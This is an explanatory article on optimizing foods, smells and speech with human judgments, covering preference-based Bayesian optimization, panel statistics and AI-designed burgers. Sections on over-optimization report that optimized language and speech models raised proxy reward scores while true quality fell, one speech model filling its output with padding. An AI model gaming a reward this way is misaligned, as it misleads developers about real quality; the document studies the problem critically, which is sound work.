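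| Sugar | Predicted liking | Standard deviation | Prediction plus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6.2 | 0.45 | 7.1 |
| 6% | 5.7 | 0.84 | 7.4 |
| 8% | 5.2 | 0.99 | 7.1 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 7.0 |

A common rule, the upper confidence bound, picks the recipe with the highest value in the last column, which here is the 6 percent yogurt. It is similar enough to the good yogurt that it may score well, but tasting it would still add information. Picking the recipe with the highest predicted score would mean tasting the 4 percent yogurt again, and picking the most uncertain one would mean jumping to 10 percent. If the panel gives the 6 percent yogurt a 7.0, the prediction for 8 percent rises from 5.2 to 5.9 and its standard deviation falls to 0.82, even though nobody has tasted the 8 percent yogurt. The loop continues until the budget runs out.

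A standard Gaussian process assumes that every ingredient or setting can vary continuously, but in a real kitchen, a stove has numbered heat settings and an ingredient comes in a few brands.

Greg Kochanski and colleagues at Google applied the method to cookies in 2017. Citing that work, Erarslan and colleagues write that tasters find it difficult to give absolute scores. Preferential Bayesian optimization avoids this difficulty by having people pick the better of two samples.

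### Comparing each sample with the last

Most preferential methods count only the comparisons, as if samples cost nothing to make. Consecutive preferential Bayesian optimization (CPBO), which Erarslan and colleagues first posted in November 2025, also counts the cost of making samples. If making a sample costs c<sub>p</sub> and judging a pair costs c<sub>e</sub>, comparing two new samples costs 2c<sub>p</sub> + c<sub>e</sub>. Comparing one new sample with the last one costs c<sub>p</sub> + c<sub>e</sub>, and comparing it with five earlier ones costs c<sub>p</sub> + 5c<sub>e</sub>. The table shows roughly what a budget of 30 covers.

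| Costs | Two new samples | New sample against the last | New sample against five earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making free, judging 1 | 30 comparisons, 60 samples | 30 comparisons, 30 samples | 30 comparisons, 6 samples |
| Making 1, judging 1 | 10 comparisons, 20 samples | 15 comparisons, 15 samples | 25 comparisons, 5 samples |
| Making 1, judging free | 15 comparisons, 30 samples | 30 comparisons, 30 samples | 150 comparisons, 30 samples |

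The researchers simulated all three strategies on seven test problems. When only judging counted against the budget, comparing two new samples usually worked best. When only making samples counted, comparing each new sample with five earlier ones worked best on all seven problems. When both counted equally and the budget was 30, comparing each new sample with the previous one found the best sample on five problems, often by a small margin, and tied on another.

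The method was designed for food extrusion, in which a machine heats plant protein and pushes it through a die to give it a fibrous, meat-like structure. Making a new sample takes five to ten minutes, and judging it takes about as long. Operators have to judge samples while they are warm, so they can compare a new sample only with the one just before it unless they reheat older ones.

Since one side of each comparison is already fixed, the algorithm chooses only the new settings x. It picks the x with the highest value of

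α(x) = H(R) − E[H(R | f\*)].

R is the operator's answer, f\* is the quality of the best possible sample, and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. H(R) is how unpredictable the answer is now, and the subtracted term is how unpredictable it would still be if f\* were known. The difference is the expected information from the answer about the best possible quality.

The operator can pick either sample or answer "no difference". The indifference band γ, which the researchers call a just-noticeable difference (JND), affects which settings are worth trying. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the noise in each judgment, σ, is 0.1. If the algorithm predicts that the new sample will be better by 0.05, the operator will almost certainly answer "no difference". If it predicts an advantage of 1.0, the operator will almost certainly pick the new sample. Both answers are so predictable that they would provide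 little information. At a predicted advantage of 0.5, the operator is about equally likely to pick the new sample or answer "no difference", so the algorithm favors settings with a predicted advantage of about that size.

This effect is weaker when judgments are noisy. The researchers set σ to 0.04 in their model and γ to 0.04 in most of their simulations. With those values, an operator comparing two identical samples would say "no difference" only 52 percent of the time.

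### How well it worked in simulation

The seven test problems were mathematical functions scaled from 0 to 1, and the judge was simulated. The table shows how far each method's final recommendation fell short of the true best after 30 rounds, averaged over 30 runs. EUBO is an earlier method, which the researchers restricted to the same consecutive comparisons.

| Test function | Expected ties | EUBO | CPBO with γ set to zero | CPBO with γ learned |
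|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 21% | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Six-Hump | 34% | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Bohachevsky | 11% | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Levy13 | 17% | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| Bukin6 | 10% | 0.126 | 0.155 | 0.115 |
| Cross-in-Tray | 20% | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.150 |
| Ackley | 21% | 0.149 | 0.163 | 0.093 |

CPBO did best on all seven functions, and its advantage was statistically significant on all but Cross-in-Tray. It also did well with more variables. On a 12-variable problem, its shortfall after 100 rounds was 0.022, compared with 0.214 for EUBO.

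The comparison favors CPBO, though, because the competing methods can't use ties. Each simulated tie was replaced with a random winner for those methods, whereas real people may lean toward the better sample. Without ties, EUBO gave better recommendations than CPBO. Even with ties expected in 15 percent of comparisons, EUBO was slightly ahead on Branin and Six-Hump, two of the smoother functions that the researchers consider most like human preferences.

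### Three operators and an extruder

Erarslan and colleagues then tried CPBO on a mixture of half pea protein isolate and half hemp protein concentrate. CPBO set the extruder's temperature, water feed and screw speed, which had 16,065 possible combinations. Testing them all at ten minutes each would take more than 2,600 hours.

An independent operator first made 15 samples spread across the range of settings and froze them. Three other operators, from novice to expert, each compared reheated portions of these samples in sequence. Each then made 15 more by following the algorithm's suggestions, which brought each operator's total to 30 samples and 29 comparisons. They were told to judge overall quality from features such as fiber length, toughness and tearing force, so the trial tested structure rather than flavor. Each operator answered "no difference" two to four times.

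All three operators were satisfied with the final sample. They then made one to four attempts to beat it with their own settings, and none preferred the results. The algorithm had recommended different settings to each operator because their preferences differed.

Nobody ran the same task with another algorithm or with an unaided operator given the same number of samples, so the trial doesn't show that CPBO saved time or found a better product. The researchers say a controlled repetition would have taken too much machine time, material and labor. One to four attempts are also a weak test of a recommendation based on 30 samples.

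Another weakness of the design is that the newer sample in each pair is also the warmer one, and CPBO doesn't model order or carry-over effects. If operators slightly favor the fresher sample, the algorithm could count that preference as steady improvement. Occasionally reheating two earlier samples in the opposite order would help check for this bias.

### Letting an expert choose what to vary

CPBO adjusted three settings, but a yogurt recipe can draw on dozens of ingredients. Testing just a low and a high amount of each takes 8 recipes for three ingredients, 128 for seven and more than a million for twenty. *Expert-guided Bayesian optimization for sustainable protein formulation* addresses this by having an expert, a person or a language model, pick a few variables for the algorithm to optimize. The expert can add more later. FoodBev Media's *AI-powered research improves sensory performance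 of plant-based dairy products* reports that NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, accepted the research and that the system is open source.

The method, known as EGBO, can fall short of the best possible recipe by leaving out useful ingredients or by not finding the best amounts of those included. The first loss is called the selection gap, and the second is called the optimization gap. Suppose the best yogurt using any ingredients scores 0.98, the best using the chosen seven scores 0.95, and the search reaches 0.90. Then the selection gap is 0.03 and the optimization gap is 0.05. Adding ingredients can shrink the selection gap but makes the search harder. If the expert leaves out something essential, more tastings of the same ingredients can't make up for it, and the method can do worse than random search.

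The version guided by a language model beat every method the researchers compared it with on FormulateBench, their set of 24 simulated plant-based formulation tasks. The researchers then used EGBO on two real foods, a yogurt and a plant-based cottage cheese. The yogurt project, described at the start, ran for ten rounds of three recipes each. The trained panel's scores improved by 29 percent for the yogurt and 26 percent for the cottage cheese.

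Small batches were probably a sensible choice. *Practical Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Discovery* found that, with the same total number of experiments, optimization with smaller batches reached its best results faster and identified more of the top candidates. If all thirty recipes had been tested in one batch, the algorithm couldn't have used the first few results to choose the rest. But each extra round requires another panel session, and counting only recipes leaves out that work.

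The researchers also compared EGBO with one professional food scientist, who had the same 40-hour budget. Accounts of the result differ:

- The paper's abstract gives final scores of 0.992 for EGBO and 0.850 for the food scientist.
- IFT reports that EGBO finished within 1 percent of the target and the food scientist within 15 percent, which matches those scores if the target is 1.
- Anna Thomas of the Food Intelligence Lab, in Food Ingredients First's *Open-source AI lab aims to close taste and texture gaps*, puts the advantage at 17 percent, which is 0.992 divided by 0.850.
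- Panos Kostopoulos, whose company Proxy Foods AI helped develop EGBO, says in Protein Production Technology's *The intelligence layer* (2026) that the food scientist made "about half of the progress".

The last figure depends on the original yogurt's score. If the 29 percent gain means 0.29 points on the scoring scale, the original yogurt scored about 0.70, and the food scientist gained 0.15, or 51 percent as much as EGBO. If it means 29 percent of the original score, that score was about 0.77, and the food scientist gained only 36 percent as much. The accounts therefore agree best if the gain is in points, assuming that EGBO and the food scientist started with the same yogurt.

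Either way, the comparison rests on one attempt by one food scientist and one run of EGBO. Another scientist or a second run might have done much better or worse. Soham Patnaik of the Food Intelligence Lab told IFT that the team wants more trials before generalizing. The highest of 30 noisy scores also tends to be an overestimate.

The scores came from a trained panel, and neither the abstract nor these press accounts mention consumers tasting the finished products. According to Food Ingredients First, the yogurt matched the dairy version on consistency, creaminess and tanginess. That is good evidence that it resembled dairy yogurt on those attributes, but not that people liked it as much. Thomas says panels will still be needed to assess how much consumers like a product.

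### Replying to a smell in words

A person who smells a poor imitation of basil may not know how to score it but can say it should be earthier. *AromaGen* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, first posted April 2026) used such comments to adjust mixtures of 12 odorants. A user describes a smell, and a language model sets the proportions. A device worn around the neck then releases the odorants in half-second puffs. For a mixture of three odorants at 50, 30 and 20 percent, it releases 15, 9 and 6 puffs over about 15 seconds. The user can then ask for a change, such as "a little more grassy and less floral", and the model revises the mixture.

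AromaGen also keeps a record of past mixtures, with people's seven-point ratings of how closely each one matched its target and any comments. For a new request, it retrieves the five entries with the most similar targets. The language model treats mixtures rated 6 or 7 as good examples, and those rated 4 or below mainly as examples of what to avoid. Developers don't have to retrain the model for it to use new ratings. Unlike Bayesian optimization, AromaGen doesn't explicitly estimate uncertainty or choose mixtures to gain information.

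The main study used 50 real smells, from oranges to blue cheese, and divided 60 people into three groups of 20. One group smelled mixtures that AromaGen made using past ratings, another smelled mixtures made by human experts, and the third smelled mixtures made by the same language model without past ratings. The experts were a barista who researches taste, a pastry chef and a perfumer. Each expert made all 50 smells and rated their own versions. For each smell, the researchers kept the version with the highest rating, after correcting for differences in how the experts used the scale.

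Every participant judged 12 smells while blindfolded. For each one, they smelled the real target and learned its name, then tried to pick its imitation from three samples. The other two samples were an imitation of a different smell and a real object with a different smell. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

| Mixture made by | Correct choices | Similarity before feedback | Similarity after feedback |
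|---|---|---|---|
| AromaGen with past ratings | 70.8% | 4.09 | 4.65 |
| Human experts | 69.6% | 3.79 | 4.05 |
| Language model without past ratings | 63.7% | 3.77 | No feedback stage |

All three groups did far better than chance, but the differences between them before feedback weren't statistically significant. The task was fairly easy, because an imitation of an orange only has to smell more like an orange than, say, garlic does. Participants still recognized only 45 percent of sweet and gourmand smells, and only four of 14 people picked out the cinnamon roll.

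The study also can't show how much past ratings help with an unfamiliar smell. Three researchers had built the first set of ratings using the same 50 smells that participants later judged, and the database grew during the study. The groups took part one after another instead of in random order, so changes in the equipment or procedure could also have affected the results.

Participants could comment on mixtures made by AromaGen or the experts, and the language model then revised them. Participants commented on 68 percent of AromaGen's mixtures and 48 percent of the experts'. After revision, the average similarity of these mixtures rose from 3.50 to 4.32 for AromaGen and from 3.48 to 4.02 for the experts. Nearly all stopped after one revision.

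Some of the gain would probably have occurred without any change to the mixtures. People mostly commented on mixtures they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to be higher the next time. If repeated ratings correlate at 0.7, as in the study of odor genes by Li and colleagues, an average of 3.50 would rise to about 3.68, which would account for 0.18 of AromaGen's 0.82-point gain. Participants also knew that the device had responded to their comments, which may have raised their expectations. The researchers could have measured both effects by presenting some unchanged mixtures as revisions.

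Comments give a direction but rarely an amount. Participants used "more" 278 times and "less" 60 times, and the language model had to set the size of each change. Comments also can't supply an odorant that the device doesn't contain, so its 12 odorants impose a selection gap like EGBO's. In a smaller study, five people requested 50 smells of their own, including "Sister's hug", which got a 7, and "the beach", which got a 1. Similarity rose from 2.94 to 4.09 for the 32 smells they refined, but a seafood pasta still lacked fishiness after repeated attempts.

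### What people supply and what the loop keeps

| | CPBO | EGBO | AromaGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply | A choice between two samples, or "no difference" | A trained panel's attribute scores | A similarity rating and optional comments |
| Tastings or smellings | 30 samples and 29 comparisons per operator | 30 yogurts, each rated by a panel | 12 smells per person, usually with one revision or none |
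| What it can use next time | A map of one operator's preferences for one protein mixture | Recipes with scores for named attributes | Rated mixtures and comments that the language model retrieves |

Choices are the easiest to collect but the hardest to reuse. When the protein mixture changes, the best extruder settings may change too, and the operator has to start again.

Attribute scores take more work because someone has to train the panel, but they are easier to reuse. If the developer later wants a tangier yogurt, they only have to change h in the two-stage reward h(a(x)). The scores may not apply to cottage cheese, though, because the same ingredient could have a different effect there.

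AromaGen has the most direct way to reuse results, because a comment about one smell can affect the mixture for another. Its versions with and without past ratings differed by 7 percentage points. A study would need about 680 independent judgments per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and this one had 240.

### Optimizing without new tastings

Instead of running a loop, researchers can train a reward model once on existing scores and let an optimizer search against it with no further tastings. Tagkopoulos and colleagues used their model of 70 recipes this way to reduce the predicted saltiness of the pea soup, cut the sugar in a chocolate-hazelnut spread and increase the savory taste of a ketchup. *Suggesting Cooking Recipes Through Simulation and Bayesian Optimization* goes further and turns chefs' beliefs into simulated scores, such as low quality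 whenever the oven is very hot, so the algorithm can suggest a recipe without anyone cooking during the search.

An offline search takes much less effort per candidate, and an optimizer can score a million recipes in a morning. But the search can't show that the model is wrong. Suppose true liking depends on sourness as in the earlier example, with a peak of 7.5 at a sourness of 5. The training data contain only two mild yogurts, one with a sourness of 2 and a liking score of 6.6, the other with a sourness of 4 and a score of 7.4. A straight line through those points predicts a score of 9.4 at a sourness of 9, so an offline optimizer allowed to go up to 9 recommends a sourness of 9.

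In a loop, people taste that yogurt and give it 5.9. A curve through the three results puts the peak at 5, and the next yogurt scores 7.5. Noisy scores would slow the correction but not change the process. The optimizer tends to pick recipes the model scores too high, and tasting them supplies the data the model lacks.

Repeated rounds of judging correct errors in the model, but not a badly chosen target. The panel's scoring can also drift between rounds, which can make the recipes seem to improve unless each round includes a control sample.

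Developers can combine the two approaches. They use a reward model to score thousands of candidates, make a few of the best and some with uncertain scores, and retrain the model on people's judgments of them. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a model like theirs could eventually be part of such a loop. Kostopoulos wants to do about 90 percent of the work on a computer and keep the laboratory for validation and targeted changes.

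The same arrangement suits chatbots, because people can't judge every answer a model produces during reinforcement learning. A developer can periodically pause training, have people compare a sample of the newest answers, and update the reward model before continuing. The sample should include answers the reward model scores unusually high, because mistakes in those scores influence training the most.

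## Checking that a predicted improvement is real

When an optimization run ends, the developer has a recipe that scores higher than the original, but people may not find it any better. The panel may have scored it too high by chance. The reward model may have overrated it because the training data contained nothing like it. Or the recipe may have improved on every attribute the panel rated while getting worse in some other way, such as a pea soup no longer containing peas.

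### The luck of the best score

Suppose a developer makes 30 yogurts that all have a true liking of 6.0, and each yogurt's panel average has a standard error of 0.3. The highest of 30 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the top yogurt will score about 6.0 + 2.04 × 0.3 = 6.6, an apparent gain of 0.6 points that is entirely due to chance.

Retasting removes this bias because the luck that made one yogurt the winner doesn't carry over to a new session, where its score will average 6.0. The developer has to use the new score alone, since averaging it with the old one would keep half the bias. Retasting the top three and picking the best would add a new bias of about 0.25 points. The final score should come from a session that wasn't used to choose the winner, with the original recipe served alongside.

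If the yogurts really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the expected share when true quality and noise both follow bell curves. The share is the variance of true quality divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise, which is also the weight used in shrinkage. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the expected share is 50 percent when true quality has the same standard deviation and 80 percent when true quality has a standard deviation of 0.6.

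### Over-optimization

Under those assumptions, luck makes a gain look larger than it is, but recipes with higher scores are still better on average. Over-optimization is more serious because, past some point, raising the score makes the recipe worse.

Gao and colleagues measured this in language models. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimized a language model against the smaller models, and scored its answers with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the score being optimized kept rising.

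They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the gain in the gold score is

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α measures how useful the reward model is at first, and β measures how quickly it becomes misleading. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. With 60,000 answers, the gain falls to 1.16. The researchers found the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions were accurate for up to 60,000.

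Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A penalty for moving away from the original language model didn't measurably improve the gold score at any given distance from that model. It had the same effect as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. Their formula predicts that collecting new labels and retraining the reward model k times during training would add βd log k to the gain, but they didn't test this.

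Over-optimization also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as an outside judge and found over-optimization in methods that train a language model directly on preferences. Correcting for answer length didn't fix it and may have made it worse.

More data allows more optimization, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that is roughly proportional to

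√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows. Allowing K to grow faster than log M therefore risks over-optimization. The reasoning resembles the yogurt example. Comparisons can only help to choose among answers that people have judged, and the expected best of n random draws grows only about as fast as √(2 log n).

The researchers tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range, √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57 percent for a straight line in M. A curve based on plain log M explained 99.0 percent, so the exact shape is uncertain. Both this experiment and the 2022 one used a gold model in place of people, so neither could detect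 a quality that people care about but the gold model doesn't measure.

Image generators show that third kind of failure clearly. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* that a reward for correctly spelled text in an image doesn't measure the rest of the picture. Preference training can then push the generator away from the kinds of images it originally learned to make. A reward that covers the whole image can cause the same drift, but people are less likely to notice because the pictures still look good.

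One remedy adds a term that keeps the generator close to images people preferred. On a small test problem, it raised a combined score for preference and realism from 0.629 to 0.899. Adding ordinary training on preferred samples to the usual method raised the score to 0.857, so most of the benefit came from staying close to good examples rather than from the exact formula. With the image generator SD3.5-M, the remedy improved text accuracy by 47.5 percent and the average of four measures by 16 percent.

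### Why the optimizer gets no warning

An optimizer that can't taste has only the score, so nothing else in the system can reveal an error that a cook would taste, such as too much lemon. Finding these errors requires new tastings. A second reward model trained on the same ratings is a weak safeguard because it has the same gaps. If no panelist ever rated pea flavor, both models can give a high score to a pea soup made without peas.

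### Five checks, from cheapest to most expensive

1. Limit how far candidates can move from recipes that people have tasted. A separate limit for each ingredient isn't enough, because a yogurt could combine the most sugar and the most acid that anyone has tasted, even though nobody has tasted the two together. A limit on the distance to the nearest tasted recipe covers combinations too. The developer can extend it after people taste recipes at the edge.

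2. Penalize uncertainty. In the earlier sugar example, the algorithm added two standard deviations to each prediction and chose the 6 percent yogurt for the next tasting. To choose a yogurt to sell, the developer should subtract them instead. That gives 5.3 for the 4 percent yogurt and 4.0 for the 6 percent one, so the 4 percent yogurt wins. This check fails when a model is confidently wrong, as a straight line can be about very sour yogurt.

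3. After the ratings, ask tasters whether anything is wrong with the sample. If one person in ten notices a soapy taste and mentions it, a group of 30 will include at least one such person 96 percent of the time. The developer should ask the same question about the original recipe, because people invited to find faults will usually find some. Complaints can matter a great deal. In the plant-based burger survey by Tac and Kuhl, diners who reported an off-flavor rated the flavor 1.07 points lower on a seven-point scale, with the other flavor attributes held constant, and those who called a burger tough rated its texture 1.33 points lower.

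4. Have a second panel score the finalist and the original, and never use its scores for training. Its members should be different people, so that they don't share the first panel's habits. If they use the same list of attributes, though, they'll share its omissions. The panel also stops being independent if the developer uses it to choose. Picking the best of ten equally good recipes by its scores would bring back a bias of about 0.46 points, at a standard error of 0.3.

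5. Run a blind consumer test of one recipe against the original, with the number of people and the main question fixed in advance. A developer who checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant one will wrongly find a difference about 14 percent of the time, instead of 5 percent.

### How many people a preference test needs

If p is the true share of people who prefer the new recipe, the number needed for a paired test is about

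n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))/(p − 0.5)]².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real preference. For p = 0.6,

n = [(0.98 + 0.41)/0.1]² = 194.

Rounding up to 200 people lets the developer serve each yogurt first to 100 of them, and the new recipe then needs at least 115 votes. If a fifth of people are likely to answer "no difference" and the developer plans to discard those answers, the test needs about 243 people. Smaller preferences take many more people to detect. The test needs only 85 people if the true share is 65 percent, but about 780 if it is 55 percent.

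The developer has to choose p based on how large a preference would justify the change. The gain the optimizer predicted is probably too high, so using it to choose p would make the test too small. The test should collect liking scores as well as votes.

### Five AI-designed burgers and the Big Mac

*Generative artificial intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers* (Tac, Gardner and Kuhl, 2026) provides a public example of a blind consumer test. The researchers trained a model on 2,216 burger recipes from Food.com, which together used 146 ingredients. One part of the model chooses the ingredients and the other chooses the amounts. Neither part learned from taste ratings.

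The researchers instead used popularity as a stand-in for taste. They generated a million recipes and selected the most frequent one in each category. Two recipes counted as the same if they had the same ingredients in amounts that differed by less than a factor of two. The two "delicious" burgers also had to differ from the training recipes on at least three or six ingredients. A weakness of this method is that how often the model generates a recipe isn't the same as how popular the recipe is with eaters. For example, the model produced a recipe matching the Big Mac only about once in 7.3 million tries.

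At a restaurant in San Francisco, 101 people rated all five burgers and a Big Mac on a seven-point scale without knowing which was which. In the table, a dash means the rating didn't differ significantly from the Big Mac's. The last column lists words that diners chose more often for that burger than for the Big Mac, with that burger's percentage first and the Big Mac's second.

| Burger | Overall liking | Flavor | Texture | Descriptions |
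|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Mac | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.2 | Benchmark |
| Delicious 1 (beef) | – | 5.8 | – | Meaty (67%, 42%), moist (60%, 32%) |
| Delicious 2 (beef) | 5.7 | 5.8 | – | Meaty (66%, 42%), smoky (47%, 4%) |
| Sustainable 1 (mushroom) | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 | Earthy (63%, 2%), soft (50%, 25%) |
| Sustainable 2 (beef and mushroom) | – | – | – | Smoky (55%, 4%), moist (49%, 32%) |
| Nutritious (bean) | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 | Earthy (55%, 2%), dry (51%, 18%) |

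The bean burger was clearly less enjoyable than the Big Mac. It scored 63 out of 100 on a US government index of healthy eating, compared with 34 for the Big Mac, and had about a sixth of the environmental impact. But its overall rating was 1.5 points lower and slightly below the neutral point of 4. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the model can improve nutrition "while maintaining sensory acceptance".

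The mushroom burger had an environmental impact score of 0.06, compared with 0.93 for the Big Mac, and lost half a point in overall liking. According to the supplement to a preprint of the study by Tac, Gardner and Kuhl (2026), the environmental calculation excluded condiments because they weigh so little, yet this burger contained 78 grams of mayonnaise, a fifth of its weight. The second "sustainable" burger scored 1.02, slightly worse than the Big Mac, although its score in the supplement is 0.51.

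The evidence that the beef burgers beat the Big Mac is weak. Each of the three favorable differences has a p-value of about 0.04, calculated from the published averages and spreads. The study made 15 such comparisons and didn't correct for making so many. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.0033. The researchers also used a test meant for separate groups, even though the same people rated every burger. A paired test would probably have given stronger results, but perhaps not strong enough to meet that threshold. The researchers chose the five recipes before anyone tasted them, so selection bias isn't a serious concern.

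Even a clear win over the Big Mac wouldn't show that the AI's recipe was the reason. Chefs cooked the five burgers to order, while the researchers bought the Big Macs ready-made. The chefs also decided how to cook the burgers, how much salt to add, and details such as using Gruyère for "other cheese". Per 500 calories, the two delicious recipes called for 151 and 124 grams of beef, compared with an estimated 81 in a Big Mac. Some diners may have recognized the Big Mac, and the paper doesn't report the serving order. A better test would compare the AI's burgers with an ordinary human recipe that uses the same amount of beef and is cooked by the same chefs.

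In the later survey, Tac and Kuhl served six plant-based burgers in random order. One of them, a new mushroom burger, matched the Big Mac's average of 5.3 for overall liking, with less than a third of its environmental impact. It scored 0.7 points higher than the next-best of the six, a gap too large to be explained by luck in picking the top scorer. But nobody in that survey ate a Big Mac. The Big Mac's scores came from the 101 people in the first study. The researchers acknowledge that serving both burgers to the same people would be a stronger test.

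Such a test would also need more people. If the two burgers are equally good and the difference between each person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 2 points, the test would need about 380 people to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the average ratings are within 0.3 points of each other. That is nearly four times as many people as took part in either survey.

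## Applying panel methods to text, images and speech

Engineers who compress sound and video already use panels much as food companies do, to find out whether people notice a change and how much it bothers them. Many of their procedures come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets communications standards.

### How engineers rate sound and pictures

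The usual measure is the mean opinion score (MOS). Listeners rate a recording from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the MOS is the average of their ratings (*Scalable Audio-LLM System for Speech MOS Evaluation*, 2026).

ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) describes a more careful test, known as MUSHRA. A listener can switch between the original recording and several processed versions, and rates each version from 0 to 100. One version, the hidden reference, is an unlabeled copy of the original. Two others, called anchors, are copies with the high frequencies removed, so they sound worse by a known amount. Listeners train beforehand on the full range of faults and rate only one quality at a time.

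Analysts also use the hidden copies to identify poor raters. They exclude anyone who scores the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15 percent of the recordings, or who scores the better of the two anchors above 90 that often. If more than a quarter of listeners score that anchor above 90 on the same recording, the recording is probably the cause, and analysts don't count those scores against anyone.

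Some of the screening comes directly from sensory science. ITU's *Methods for Assessor Screening* (2014) cites an ISO standard on sensory experts and describes how to measure listeners' discrimination, reliability and agreement with the panel. Software shuffles each listener's scores to estimate how well random ratings would do, and analysts keep only listeners who beat that level on both discrimination and reliability. The software also reports agreement, but low agreement alone isn't grounds for exclusion, which partly avoids the problem of manufactured consensus.

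*Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (2016) sets out the steps of an older ITU rule for screening viewers who rate television pictures. The rule rejects a viewer if their scores are far from the average, usually by two standard deviations, on at least 5 percent of the videos and these extreme scores are a fairly even mix of high and low. It therefore removes erratic viewers but keeps consistently harsh ones.

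Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, argue that discarding everything a viewer said is excessive, and found that the rule misses many erratic viewers when there are a lot of them. Their model gives viewer i's score for video j as

score = q<sub>j</sub> + Δ<sub>i</sub> + noise with standard deviation σ<sub>i</sub>.

Here q<sub>j</sub> is the video's quality, Δ<sub>i</sub> is the viewer's bias and σ<sub>i</sub> is the viewer's inconsistency. The software starts from plain averages, estimates each viewer's bias and inconsistency, recalculates the averages with each score weighted by 1/σ<sub>i</sub>², and repeats until the results settle. Suppose three viewers' scores for a video, after correction for bias, are 4.0, 3.8 and 2.0, and their inconsistencies are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The plain average is 3.3, but the weighted average is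 3.8 because the third viewer's score gets a ninth of the weight of each other score. ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023) includes this method.

The model has a level for each person but no slope, so it corrects less fully for differences in how people use the scale than the mixed assessor model does. It also can't distinguish an erratic viewer from one with unusual taste. Someone who reliably prefers different videos from everyone else will have a large σ<sub>i</sub>, so their ratings will count for less. That does little harm in a study of how badly compression has damaged a picture, but it would be a serious flaw in a study of what people find funny.

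### Automatic listeners

Because listening tests are slow, engineers have trained models to predict listeners' scores. Unlike a yogurt model, these models receive the same audio that people judged. In a 2022 competition described in *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (2025), the best model's ranking of speech systems correlated at 0.94 with the listeners' ranking.

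The predictors do much worse on newer speech. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether predictors could identify the clip that listeners preferred in pairs of synthetic voices reading the same text. The table compares two of the paper's six collections.

| Method of choosing | Speech with audible flaws | Clean commercial speech |
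|---|---|---|
| SCOREQ, a predictor | 91% | 50% |
| UTMOSv2, a predictor | 90% | 53% |
| Always picking the longer clip | 52% | 52% |
| One half of the listeners, compared with the other half | 81% | 53% |

Part of the drop occurs because listeners hardly agreed about the clean voices, as the last row shows. That left little for a predictor to get right. Asonitis and colleagues give a human ceiling of 76 percent for these voices, but they calculated it only from pairs with a clear majority. The method applied earlier to TasteBench gives a ceiling of about 64 percent for all pairs, and the best predictor is still only a fifth of the way from guessing to that ceiling.

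The predictors do detect damage, and almost always scored a clean clip higher than the same clip with noise added. Most of them were trained on damaged audio, but modern systems produce little of it. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) found that such predictors also miss mispronounced words, misplaced stress and pauses in the wrong place, all of which listeners reliably notice.

More ratings help mainly with familiar material. Kusunoki, Ochiai and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences*, tested whether six predictors could identify which of two noise-removal programs listeners rated higher, or whether the two were rated about equal. The best predictor was wrong in 23 percent of comparisons on one dataset and 34 percent on another. On the second dataset, training one predictor on 300 more rated recordings raised its accuracy from 49 to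 99 percent when the programs and speakers being tested also appeared in its training data. When both were new, its accuracy was 44 percent. The 44 percent figure is more relevant to an optimizer, which is meant to produce outputs that nobody has rated.

Asonitis and colleagues also used the predictors as rewards. When they trained a speech model to raise its SCOREQ score, the score rose almost to its maximum while the speech filled with padding. Ratings from a listening test with 30 people imply that listeners would choose the original model's speech about 92 percent of the time. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent the padding. A reward that combined two predictors with a count of wrongly spoken words avoided the collapse, but listeners rated the result about the same as the original. One of those predictors had done as well on its own, so the experiment doesn't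 show that the combination helped.

### Does a language model have access to humor?

A language model can arguably perceive humor, warmth or a beautiful phrase in a way that a yogurt model can't perceive taste, because it receives the same words as a human reader. The opposing argument is that a joke is funny because of how readers react to it, and the model processes the joke without having that reaction.

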